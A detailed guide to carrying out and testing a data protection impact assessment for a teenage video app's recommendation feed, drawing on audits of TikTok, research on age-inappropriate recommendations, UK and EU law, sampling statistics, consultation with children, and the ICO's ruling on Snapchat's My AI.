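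A feed can predict children's choices well and still recommend unsuitable items. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026) measured both nDCG, which scores how well a ranking matches users' preferences, and the share of recommendations whose audience rating was too high for the child's age. It used film ratings from 6,034 people, including 222 under-18s, and records of anime watched by 39,377 people, about 16.5% of them under 18. The algorithms served children reasonably well by nDCG. But on average, 42% to 45% of the films and 32% to 48% of the anime recommended to children were rated for older viewers, depending on the algorithm. A 16-year-old in the anime data would typically get 11 such titles in a list of 25.

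The children's own choices explain part of this, since nearly 38% of the films they had watched carried such ratings. But the anime data included 174 children who had never watched anything rated for older viewers. One common algorithm still recommended at least one such title to each of them, and on average 26% of their recommendations were rated R (17 and over). A company therefore cannot assume that its system will recommend mature material only to children who have shown an interest in it.

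Audience ratings are a crude guide, and an R-rated film may not harm a 16-year-old. The algorithms also had no age filters, while a real platform might have several. The results show why the example app should not rely only on its feed's success rate to judge whether it serves teenagers fairly.

### Harmful and stereotyped content

Comparing children with adults will not show whether the feed treats some children worse than others. In the anime study, the algorithm raised the share of R-rated titles above what users had chosen by a similar amount at every age. In the film study, the increase was particularly large for children. The same kind of algorithm can produce a gap between age groups in one catalogue but not in another, so a company can learn little about its own service from a supplier's test on a different one.

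The group at risk may not match a category in equality law. In Meta's study of body-focused posts on Instagram, the gap was between teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies and everyone else. Comparing boys with girls might have shown a smaller gap or none. The example app should therefore compare children by sex, ethnicity and, where it can do so safely, known vulnerabilities.

Stereotypes need a different test because every group may see them equally often. *Mirror, Mirror* (Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera, 2025) looked for stereotypes of gender, race and religion in the top ten films and books that a range of algorithms recommended. Gender stereotypes appeared in almost every list, and no type of algorithm was consistently worse. A test like this measures how common stereotypes are, but not whether the feed sends more of them to girls than to boys. To find that out, a company would have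 to give reviewers samples from both groups' feeds without telling them which group each sample came from.

Language can also affect what a child sees. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, found that search terms used in both Russian and Kyrgyz produced significantly more Russian recommendations than Kyrgyz ones, with an odds ratio of 4.81. Children who shared a device with an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos saw more Kyrgyz recommendations than children with their own device, even when the children watched Russian videos. Sharing a device gave these children more recommendations in their family's language, though it may also make an age model less accurate. Video supply may explain some of the difference between the languages, but a DPIA should still record that difference because "undue restriction on information" is one of the harms in the Children's Code.

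### Getting the data for a bias test

To calculate the recognition rates in the example, the company must know each tested teenager's real age and ethnic group, but most apps lack reliable records of either. Collecting this data creates new risks. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist's request for help in counting the children in commercial YouTube family videos, to support stricter regulation. The work would have involved detecting the children's faces and inferring their emotions, which would have exposed them to more of the analysis that the journalist wanted to restrict. A company that labels every teenager by ethnicity to prove that its feed is fair would create a similar problem.

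Comparisons by age and sex are easier, because neither is special category data. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special category data, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless a listed condition applies. The ICO expects the DPIA to record both the condition the company relies on and the company's lawful basis.

In the UK, the most useful condition is paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets an organisation use these four kinds of data where necessary to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. The organisation must have a policy document explaining how it complies, must avoid processing that is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and must stop using a person's data if they object in writing. It cannot use the data to make decisions about a particular person. The company could therefore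 use this condition to find out that its model misses 20% of one group, but not to apply a different age threshold to each teenager in that group.

The GDPR has no equivalent EU-wide condition, so a company will usually need explicit consent unless a national law provides one. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act is narrower. It allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias is corrected. A personalised video feed is not normally on the Act's high-risk list, though some software that estimates age from faces might be. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and delaying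 the high-risk rules, so a company planning a test should check which systems the current version covers and when it applies.

A volunteer panel is often the best source of data. The company asks teenagers, and their parents where the law requires it, for explicit consent to use their age and ethnicity in a test. It must ensure that refusing has no consequences. The families who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the company may struggle to recruit enough people from small groups. With 100 teenagers from the ethnic group and 100 others, the margin of error on the 11-point gap in the example would be nearly 10 points. With 500 in each, it would be about 4 points. For face-based models, the panel would also have to supply photos, and *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) notes that access to large collections of children's faces is highly restricted.

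A company can use proxies such as surnames, neighbourhoods or language settings without asking users new questions, but mistakes in them can hide bias. Suppose a proxy selects 20,000 teenagers, only half of whom belong to the ethnic group. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the age model's, the model would miss 14.4% of the selected teenagers and 9.5% of the rest. The company would report a gap of 4.9 percentage points when the real gap is 11.1. To correct for this, it would need a panel to find out how often the proxy is wrong. An ethnicity guessed from a proxy is also likely to be special category data itself.

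Synthetic profiles avoid using real children's data. The company can create two invented viewing histories that differ only in, for example, the language of some clips, and compare the recommendations. This is a good way to test whether the feed reacts to a particular signal, but it cannot establish how often the age model misses real teenagers, because the result depends on how the designers imagine the group behaves. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogin and Pera, 2025) points out that simulations usually assume tastes stay the same, while children's tastes change as they develop. A synthetic 13-year-old who likes the same clips for a year may be a poor guide to what the feed would show a real one.

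## Checking the assessment against what the system does

To turn a factual claim in a DPIA into a test, an assessor writes down the claim, the result that would refute it, the data needed to see that result, and who can get those data. It is best to do this before looking at any data, because afterwards it is easy to explain away an unwelcome result. For a video app, the list might begin like this:

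| Claim in the DPIA | Result that would refute it | Data needed | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not profile minors for advertising" | Accounts registered as 16 see more adverts about their own interests than other 16-year-olds' accounts do | Adverts shown to test accounts that differ only in their interests | Anyone |
| "Autoplay is off by default for under-16s" | A clip starts by itself on a new account registered as 14 | New accounts on each type of device | Anyone |
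| "The feed ignores searches about dieting" | Accounts that search for diets then see more diet videos than matching accounts that do not | Feeds of paired test accounts, before and after the search | Anyone |
| "The age model mistakes at most one 12-year-old in twenty for an adult" | An error rate clearly above 5% | The model's estimates for children whose ages are known | The company or its supplier |
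| "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 videos shown to teenagers are harmful" | A clearly higher rate in a random sample | Videos shown to all teenagers, rated by reviewers | The company, or a regulator that demands them |

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim about autoplay. Checking a claim about a rate requires a sample, and the term "harmful" must be defined so that two reviewers would apply it the same way.

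Simple checks can reveal many problems. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports on a study that tested 86 child safety features on the four platforms and found more than half broken, buried or missing. An assessor should therefore check whether each safeguard exists, whether a child could find it and whether it works. Interface's *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested age checks at sign-up on eight services popular with minors, including Roblox, Discord and TikTok, and found that all eight relied on the age the user typed in.

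### Turning a harm into a scenario

A risk such as "harm to mental health" is too vague to test. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a four-step procedure for making such risks specific: study the platform and decide whom to involve, define scenarios, measure, and evaluate the results in a report that others could use to repeat the work.

A scenario names the affected person, the characteristics that matter, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. In their example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too many videos about self-harm because of TikTok's "For You" feed, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults. For the example app, a scenario might be that a 14-year-old who has started dieting (person and characteristic) sees repeated videos promoting extreme diets (harm) because the ranking formula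 rewards viewing time (platform), which could add to eating disorders among teenagers (wider effect). The company then has to define "repeated", for example as more than three of these videos a day in the first week.

Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, because they think it impossible to determine objectively how likely such harms are. They rank possible measurements by how well each would detect the harm and how difficult it would be to carry out. For the self-harm scenario, they consider collecting data on the videos themselves, running test accounts for an hour a day and surveying 1,000 users. No single measurement covers the whole scenario. Test accounts, for example, can show how fast the feed adapts but not how users feel afterwards. They also warn that a platform may respond to an audit by making the harm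 harder to measure. If it bans a hashtag, a repeat audit that counts hashtags will show an improvement even if users have moved to another one.

Meßmer and Degeling developed the method for the EU's DSA, and later research has discussed it mainly in that setting. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) object that the method still relies in practice on code reviews, document analysis and interface testing. This criticism seems a little harsh, because the original proposal includes test accounts. But the method has not become a settled standard. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which offers a decision-tree toolkit for assessing effects on fundamental rights, still describes the methods for such assessments as underdeveloped.

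### What each source of evidence can show

The company's own logs are the best evidence of what children saw, because they cover every user. Combined with a randomised experiment, they can also establish whether a change to the feed caused a change in what it showed, though the reason may remain unclear. Meßmer and Degeling cite a Twitter experiment which found that the personalised timeline amplified right-wing posts more than left-wing ones, but could not explain why. The larger problem is that the evidence is not independent, because the company chooses what to measure and which results to release.

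Researchers can run test accounts without the company's cooperation. They control what each account does, so they can change one thing, such as the declared age, and compare the feeds. But automated accounts lack a real child's friends, moods and years of viewing history, and some platforms detect such accounts and may treat them differently. A test-account audit can therefore establish that the feed can show a 13-year-old certain content, but not how many 13-year-olds see it.

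Data donated by users come from real feeds. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an earlier study in which 347 TikTok users donated data showing how often they liked videos and how much of each video they watched. However, volunteers may not be typical, and a child's viewing history is sensitive. The files may also be incomplete. When Amnesty International exported the histories of its automated TikTok accounts in 2025, 10% to 15% of the videos they had watched were missing.

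Regulators can demand documents, as the ICO did from Snap, and obtain ranking weights, earlier drafts of the DPIA and internal tests that outsiders cannot see. But what people write about a system may differ from what it does. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues examined four of the independent audits that the DSA requires. Meta's auditors relied on users' stated ages to decide whether the company knew with "reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform categorised minors and adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figure. A platform's explanations to users can also be wrong. In an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

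### Are minors profiled for advertising on TikTok?

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports how a team at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia used test accounts in December 2025 to check TikTok's compliance.

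The researchers set up four pairs of automated accounts and ran the two accounts in each pair at the same time. One was registered as a user aged 16 or 17 and the other as a user aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. All the accounts used TikTok's website through German internet connections, and only the date of birth given at sign-up indicated age. On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos. It then used the feed for an hour a day for ten days, doing the same with videos on its topic and skipping the rest.

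An AI model then examined three frames from each video and sorted the video into one of four types: formal adverts, which TikTok is paid to show; promotions the creator had labelled; unlabelled promotions; and videos that advertised nothing. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand; one agreed with the model on 90.3% of them and the other on 88.5%. The model did poorly on politics, so the team dropped the two politics accounts. TikTok showed the other six accounts 7,095 videos, including 1,346 adverts and promotions.

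The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among adverts shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests. The account of the 16-year-old interested in beauty was shown 148 promotions by creators, labelled or unlabelled, and 136 of them (91.9%) were about beauty. The other two minors' accounts were shown 89 promotions, and 5 of them (5.6%) were about beauty. The profiling effect was therefore 91.9 − 5.6 = 86.3 percentage points.

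| Interest | Formal adverts seen by the minor | Formal adverts seen by the adult | Creators' promotions seen by the minor | Profiling effect in promotions, minor | Profiling effect in promotions, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 148 | 86.3 points | 60.5 points |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 45 | 83.7 points | 67.2 points |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 44 | 93.2 points | 87.3 points |

For formal adverts, the profiling effect was between 10 and 16 points on adults' accounts, while minors' accounts showed no consistent pattern. The researchers concluded that TikTok complies with Article 28(2). There is good evidence that two of the three minors saw far fewer formal adverts than their adult counterparts, but weaker evidence that the adverts minors saw were not profiled, because the three minors saw only 28 between them.

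Creators' promotions fall outside the ban because, under the DSA, something is an advert only if the platform is paid to promote it. Of the 237 promotions that minors saw, 223 had no label. The researchers want the law to cover creators' promotions. The promotions closely matched each account's interest, but TikTok may not have targeted them deliberately. The accounts liked every video on their topic, so a feed that personalises everything would also pick promotions on that topic. That is still profiling under the GDPR, and a company that writes "we do not profile minors for advertising" in its DPIA should state whether it means only the adverts it is paid to show.

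The researchers believe their findings would hold for other topics and places. That is plausible for promotions, where the effect was large in all three pairs, but the study covered only one country and one app over ten days, with a single account for each combination of age and interest.

### Audits of harmful content

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers registered TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds and manually signalled an interest in mental health. Within three to four hours, one account's feed showed a rapid increase in videos about suicidal thoughts. The researchers then gave parts of one manual account's viewing history to 12 automated accounts and collected 402 recommendations for each version of the history. When 4.9% of the videos watched were sad or depressive, almost 13% of the new recommendations were too. When 7.6% of the videos watched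 were sad or depressive, the share of such recommendations rose to 16%. The feed responded less strongly to videos about self-harm. Because the histories all came from one manual account, the 12 accounts represent variations on one child's behaviour. TikTok did not respond to Amnesty International's invitation to comment before publication.

A more recent audit found faster changes. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* (Faisal, 2026) describes six accounts that the campaign group CCDH registered as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. Harmful videos about "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of physical perfection, appeared within eight minutes and self-harm videos within five. *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that about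 one in four recommended videos broke TikTok's own rules.

Testing needs to cover search suggestions as well as feeds. Nicolaci da Costa reports in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* that the campaign group Global Witness set up seven UK accounts as 13-year-olds, on phones with no search history, and that TikTok suggested sexualised searches to them. BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* notes that the researchers had turned on safety settings. It also reports TikTok's reply that it was committed to age-appropriate experiences and had acted immediately once it knew of the problem. Seven accounts are enough to refute a claim that a safety setting blocks such suggestions.

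Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran a larger audit between December 2025 and April 2026. They used accounts registered as 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, with three accounts for each combination of age and country. They collected 36,971 videos and had an AI model rate a sample of about a tenth, adding videos where the sample was too small. When accounts registered as 13 only scrolled, the model rated 24% to 28% of the videos they were shown as harmful, depending on the country. The figure is uncertain because the model agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and "harmful" included sexually suggestive videos that TikTok allows for adults.

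The accounts also searched for terms such as "restrictive diets" and "casino". Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but the level of harmful content in the feed afterwards returned to roughly what it had been before. On this evidence, TikTok's feed would nearly pass the test of ignoring searches about dieting. But these accounts scrolled on after a second or less, while Amnesty's accounts watched sad videos repeatedly and received more of them. A child who searches for diets will probably watch some of the results, so the example app should test accounts that search and watch as well as accounts that only search.

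Audits can disagree even about the same platform. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found little difference between what youth and adult accounts saw. According to Saffari and Pierri, *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) found that 13-year-olds' accounts met harmful videos significantly more often than 18-year-olds' accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Rates from different audits are even harder to compare. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, which based its simulated teenagers on a survey of 683 adolescents, classed 6.11% of 186,727 videos on Douyin and Kwai as potentially harmful, but its platforms, definitions of harm and account behaviour all differ from those in the TikTok audits.

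Results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and often could not reproduce their findings, perhaps because TikTok had changed its system or because the original methods had flaws. An assessor should keep the accounts' scripts and the labelling rules, date every result, and rerun the tests when the company changes the ranking model.

### How many recommendations are enough?

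Suppose the assessor wants to test the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 videos shown to teenagers are harmful, and finds no harmful videos in a sample of n. If the true rate is p and the videos are independent, the probability of that result is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the probability of a clean sample is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497, or just under 5%. It would be even lower at a higher rate of harmful videos, so a clean sample supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n videos supports a rate below about 3/n. If one harmful video turns up, the assessor would need a sample of about 4,750 to support the same conclusion. The assessor has to fix the sample size in advance, because otherwise they could keep adding videos until the claim passed.

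A feed can meet the claim and still fail this test. The example app's full-history feed shows 9 harmful videos per 10,000, just below the limit, but only about 7% of 3,000-video samples from it would contain no harmful videos. At a rate of 1 per 10,000, 74% of samples would contain none.

Unrated videos can also distort the result. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, the AI model's safety filter blocked ratings for about 1.1% of videos, apparently most often the explicit ones. At that rate, about 33 videos in a sample of 3,000 would go unrated. If 1 in 1,000 videos were harmful, the sample would contain only about three harmful ones, so people need to review every unrated video.

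The calculation also assumes that each video is a fresh draw, which is false within one feed. If a teenager watches a diet video to the end, the next few recommendations are more likely to be about diets, and if she never does, they may never appear. The 3,000 videos that one account sees in a month are therefore much weaker evidence than 3,000 videos from different teenagers. A standard approximation for the number of independent videos that a sample is worth is:

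n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of videos from each account, and ρ measures how alike videos from the same account are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. In the example app, where 1% of teenagers receive half of the harmful videos, ρ is about 0.02. That sounds negligible, but its effect is large when each account supplies many videos:

| Accounts | Videos from each | Total | Worth in independent videos | Rate that a clean sample rules out |
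|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 49 | About 59 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,007 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,542 | About 1.2 in 1,000 |

A small sample of accounts can also miss the most exposed teenagers. An assessor needs 299 randomly chosen teenagers for a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 1% of users, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. This calculation doesn't apply to test accounts, because they aren't randomly chosen teenagers. If they all behave like typical users, the exposed group will be missing however many accounts there are, so some of them need to imitate that group.

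Agreement between test accounts can be misleading when the accounts all behave the same way. Saffari and Pierri recalculated the margins of error for their search experiment to allow for videos coming from the same account. Most barely changed, though the largest increase was 85%. But the three accounts in each group ran the same script, and real 13-year-olds differ from each other far more than those accounts did.

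Published audits differ widely in how many accounts they use and how many videos they collect from each. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) uses data from 2023 in which 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok yielded 7,920 items, or 20 each. The Kempelen audit collected a similar number of videos from six accounts, almost 1,200 each. Many short feeds are better for estimating how common a type of content is, while a few long ones can show whether a feed becomes more extreme as the system collects more data about a user. The company behind the example app can do both. It can draw 3,000 videos at random from its logs, nearly all of which would come from different teenagers, and run a few dozen test accounts for a month, some of them behaving like a 14-year-old who has just started dieting.

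## Consulting children, choosing safeguards and signing off

Besides testing what a feed shows teenagers, the company has to find out what they think of it and decide what to change and whether to launch. In the ICO's procedure, consultation comes before the test of necessity, but a company can also consult teenagers again later, when it has results to show them.

### Whom to ask, and about what

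The ICO expects larger organisations to consult children and parents in some form in most cases. They can ask existing users, run market research or user tests, or approach children's rights groups. The ICO also suggests independent advice from experts in child development, especially for services that many children use. A company can skip consultation if it is impossible, unnecessary or wholly disproportionate, but it must record that decision and be ready to justify it. In its general guidance, the ICO adds that consultation might compromise commercial confidentiality or undermine security. That could excuse a company from describing an unreleased feature to the public, but it would hardly excuse a video app with 200,000 teenage users from asking some of them about their current feed.

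Teenagers can explain how feeds work and how feeds affect them. *A Seat at The Table* (Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) reports on five focus groups, each lasting about two hours, with 87 Irish pupils aged 15 to 18. The pupils sat at small tables and discussed six scenarios, such as opening an app for one video and losing an hour. They understood that their viewing shaped their recommendations and that platforms earned more from adverts when they watched for longer. Many liked personalisation but found that it made the apps harder to leave. Some described feeds that moved from dress ideas to pornography, or that got worse after 10 pm. Many thought that reporting a video rarely worked, and more of them scrolled quickly past unwanted videos than reported them.

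*Consulting children on protection of children online safety proposals* describes a larger exercise, in which researchers for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, asked 112 children aged 8 to 17 about specific safeguards. The 67 who discussed recommendations and moderation generally wanted services to remove harmful content. They doubted that ranking it lower would help, because they expected to scroll down to it anyway, and some said that blurring it would make them curious. Most of the 48 who discussed tools such as blocking and "see less of this" welcomed them, but worried that the tools would leave children responsible for their own safety.

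Companies should ask children about each feature separately. *Findings from the consultation with children on The Digital Fairness Act (DFA)* (Janta, Copping and colleagues, 2026) reports an EU survey of 4,786 children aged 12 to 17, in which 32% liked apps and algorithms choosing what they saw next and 26% disliked it. Endless scrolling was less popular, with 37% against it. A single question about "the feed" would have hidden this difference. The sample was not representative, since 71% of the children came from Germany or Romania.

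Children are good judges of what they experience, such as whether a "not interested" button works or an explanation makes sense, but they cannot see the scores a company has inferred about them or compare their feed with everyone else's. According to the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms*, 42% of 12-to-17-year-olds surveyed in five European countries did not notice that algorithms were shaping their feeds. The company behind the example app could therefore show volunteers their own topic scores and ask which ones surprise or bother them.

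A consultation can easily miss the children most at risk. In the example app, 1% of teenagers receive half of the harmful videos, so a random group of 87 teenagers would have a 42% chance of including none of that 1% (0.99⁸⁷ ≈ 0.42). Nyhan and colleagues arranged with teachers that pupils with significant mental health needs did not have to take part. That was a sensible precaution in a classroom, but a company that copied it would hear even less from the children it most needs to protect. Ofcom's researchers also held individual interviews with children who had experienced online harm, which is a better way to consult this group.

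The company does not have to do what children ask. If most of the children consulted wanted to keep the full-history feed, the company could still drop it to protect the 2,000 most exposed teenagers. The ICO would expect the company to record why it went against the children's views.

### Choosing safeguards

For each risk, the ICO wants companies to consider changing the service and to look for measures that do not rely on children engaging with privacy information. Ofcom's consultation supports this, since most children who discussed terms of service said they scrolled past them, and most thought they would be unlikely to read a simpler version either.

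For the example app, the main options compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Change to the app | Risk it mainly reduces | Main weakness | Must the child act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling off by default | Shows followed accounts and popular videos unless the teenager turns personalisation on | Tracking; feeds that concentrate harmful videos on a few users | A prompt may persuade most teenagers to turn it on | No |
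| No stored inferred traits | Deletes topic scores and embeddings when each session ends | Sensitive guesses; feeds that return to a vulnerability day after day | The feed can still learn a theme within a session | No |
| Limit on repeated themes | Shows at most five diet clips a day | Long runs of similar videos | Works only for themes the company lists and can recognise | No |
| Reset button | Clears the history behind recommendations | Being stuck with an unwanted theme | The feed can learn the same theme again | Yes |
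| Breaks | Stops the feed for ten minutes every hour, and overnight | Excessive use and lost sleep | Does not change what the feed shows | No, if the user cannot dismiss them |

A limit on themes is useful where a company can recognise a subject but cannot reliably tell which videos about it are harmful. Suppose one of the most exposed teenagers sees 30 diet clips a day, and these include all 4.5 harmful videos she sees. If the limit cuts the 30 clips to five and the harmful share stays at 15%, she will see 0.75 harmful videos a day, or about five a week. Switching to session signals would cut this to one harmful video every 20 days if the harmful videos were spread evenly. The limit is therefore useful alongside that switch but would not replace it well. The limit also requires the app to count the diet clips each teenager has seen, so the company should delete the count every night and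 keep it out of the ranking model.

A reset button does much less. If 10% of the 2,000 most exposed teenagers pressed it, the other 1,800 would gain nothing. The 200 who did might not benefit for long, since Amnesty International's test account on TikTok was receiving more and more videos about suicidal thoughts within hours. The button is worth having because it gives teenagers some control, but the company should not lower a risk score because of it.

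Young people generally support breaks that work. DSIT's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), which summarises research for the UK government, reports that 84% of young people in a representative survey of over 9,000 10-to-21-year-olds supported daily limits, overnight limits or both. At related events, several young people said they had found app timers easy to override. One of the Irish teenagers suggested a "non-negotiable" timer. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design breach Digital Services Act* also criticises TikTok's time-management tools as easy to dismiss, and questions its parental controls because parents need time and skill to set them up. These findings from February 2026 are preliminary and concern a different law, but the same weaknesses matter in a DPIA.

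The best combination for the example app is to leave profiling off by default and offer teenagers an optional session-based feed with theme limits, enforced breaks and no stored traits. The company can also show adverts without inferred traits. The ICO's *Children’s Code Strategy progress update* (2024), based on a review of 34 platforms, found that some appeared to tailor children's adverts using very little data, such as age and country.

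### Signing off

Before making its final decision, the company must record the data protection officer's advice on whether the processing complies with the law and can go ahead. Managers can overrule the officer if they record their reasons. The form in the ICO's *Step 7* has separate entries for the people who approve the measures, approve the residual risks, and accept or overrule the advice. The officer should not approve the residual risks, because the ICO warns against giving the officer duties that conflict with independent advice. In the EU, the EDPB expects a responsible official, such as the chief executive, to validate the finished assessment.

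The company then records whether it has eliminated, reduced or accepted each risk. Suppose a trial of the new design confirms that the session-based feed spreads harmful videos evenly. The scores for 13-to-15-year-olds might be:

| Risk | Full-history feed | New design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated videos promoting extreme diets | Possible, severe: high | Remote, severe: medium | Reduced |
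| Feeling worse after comparison with idealised bodies | Probable, significant: high | Probable, significant: high | Unchanged |
| Theft of viewing histories | Remote, severe: medium | Remote, minimal: low | Reduced |

The first risk falls because repeated exposure becomes less likely, but an eating disorder would be just as serious. The second stays high because idealised bodies are common in popular videos, whether or not the app profiles anyone. The company could extend its theme limit to clips about appearance and test again. If it cannot reduce the risk, or decides that doing so would cost too much, it must consult the regulator under Article 36 before starting the processing.

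In the UK, the company sends the ICO its DPIA with details of the processing, the safeguards and each organisation's role. The ICO says within 10 days whether it accepts the case, and has the same eight to 14 weeks as an EU regulator to give written advice. The ICO stops work while it waits for missing information. It may let the company proceed, recommend further safeguards, issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing. The company can appeal to a tribunal against a limit or ban, but can challenge a warning only through judicial review.

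The company scores its own residual risk and has a strong incentive to avoid this delay. Changing "probable" to "possible" in the second row would turn a high risk into a medium one and remove the duty to consult. An assessor should therefore ask what measurement justified each lower score.

The last choice is whether to publish the assessment, since few outsiders can check it otherwise. The ICO calls publication good practice and suggests redacting sensitive details or publishing a summary if a company has concerns about security or trade secrets. The example app could publish its purposes, ranking weights, risk scores and test results, and withhold the signals that would help a 12-year-old get past the age model.

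### When to reopen the assessment

The example app retrains its models every week, so a full reassessment each time would mean 52 a year. Nobody would do them properly. The company can instead agree in advance which changes reopen which parts:

| Trigger | Threshold for the example app | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New signal | Any new data, or a new use of existing data, such as adding pauses to the ranking model | Description, necessity and risks, before launch |
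| New ranking weights | The first ten videos change in more than 5% of teenagers' sessions | Purpose, proportionality and tests of harmful content |
| New supplier model | Any new version of the age model or safety classifier | Error rates, by age and group |
| Shift in a monitored rate | Ten or more harmful videos in a weekly sample of 10,000 | Risks and safeguards |
| Outside change | New law, research or public concern about a feature | Whichever parts it affects |

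A small change to a ranking weight can affect the order of recommendations more than a large one. In the earlier example, clip A ranks above clip B when each second of expected viewing adds 0.1 points. If the company cuts that weight by 80%, to 0.02, A still ranks higher, by 1.45 points to 1.40. Cutting it by another 0.01 puts B ahead, by 1.25 to 1.05. The company should therefore rerun a sample of past sessions with the old and new weights and count how often the order changes. Someone other than the product director who sets the weights should use the result to decide whether to reopen the assessment.

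The threshold for harmful videos balances false alarms against missed problems. If the session-based feed normally shows 5 harmful videos per 10,000 and each video in the sample comes from a different teenager's feed, chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the rate rose to 9 per 10,000, the level of the full-history feed, the alarm would sound in 41% of weeks, and there would be an 80% chance of it sounding within three weeks. With a larger sample, the company would catch the change sooner. The company also needs an alarm for the number of teenagers who see several harmful videos a day, because the average could stay at 5 per 10,000 while fewer teenagers each saw more of them.

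When a company buys in a model, its contract should require the supplier to announce new versions before installing them. Otherwise an update could double the number of teenagers who get the adult feed before anyone at the company knows about it.

### Signs of a failed process

Readers can spot some failures from dates alone, without any technical knowledge. The EDPB's form has fields for the launch date and the date the DPIA was completed. If the DPIA was completed after launch, it could not have influenced the design that children first used. Similarly, a data protection officer's advice dated after the final decision came too late to influence it.

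Safeguards without a named owner and a deadline often never get built. Companies can also overstate how complete their existing safeguards are. Under the EDPB's definition, a safeguard counts as "implemented" only if it works in the live service and there is evidence that it does. A theme limit that engineers have written but not switched on is at best partially implemented.

Identical risk scores before and after mitigation suggest that the safeguards do nothing or that nobody reassessed the risks. They can also reflect an honest assessment, as in the example app's entry on idealised bodies, but the company then has to explain them and, if the risk is high, find another safeguard or consult the regulator. It is just as suspicious if every high risk drops to medium and the company has no test results to explain why.

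## How regulators have judged real assessments

The most detailed published ruling on a DPIA for a service popular with children is the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. It covers five versions of the assessment and explains why the regulator objected to four and accepted the fifth. The other cases offer less guidance on how to write a DPIA, mostly because the companies had not carried out the one they needed.

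### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. The first version of its DPIA is dated 24 February, three days earlier. The second is dated 13 April, six days before Snap opened the chatbot to all UK users.

When a user sends My AI a message, Snap forwards it to OpenAI, whose language model writes the reply. Snap also sends some of the user's earlier messages, whether she is aged 13 to 17, her city if she has shared her location, and instructions on how My AI should behave. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms before showing it. If the message suggests she might want to buy something, Snap passes it to Microsoft, which supplies an advert for the reply. Snap also stores short summaries of past conversations, called "Memories", so that My AI can refer back to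 them.

When only subscribers could use Snapchat's chatbot, 13-to-17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its daily UK users, although they were only about 25.5% of daily subscribers in March. Their share across Snapchat as a whole was about 14.5% in 2024. A company could therefore badly misjudge how many teenagers would try a new feature if it based its estimate on its overall user base.

Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the release to all UK users. In May the ICO asked informally for the DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that the company "was not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO formally demanded every version on 19 May. Snap sent the fourth version a week later, then redacted copies of the first three, and the full texts on 5 June.

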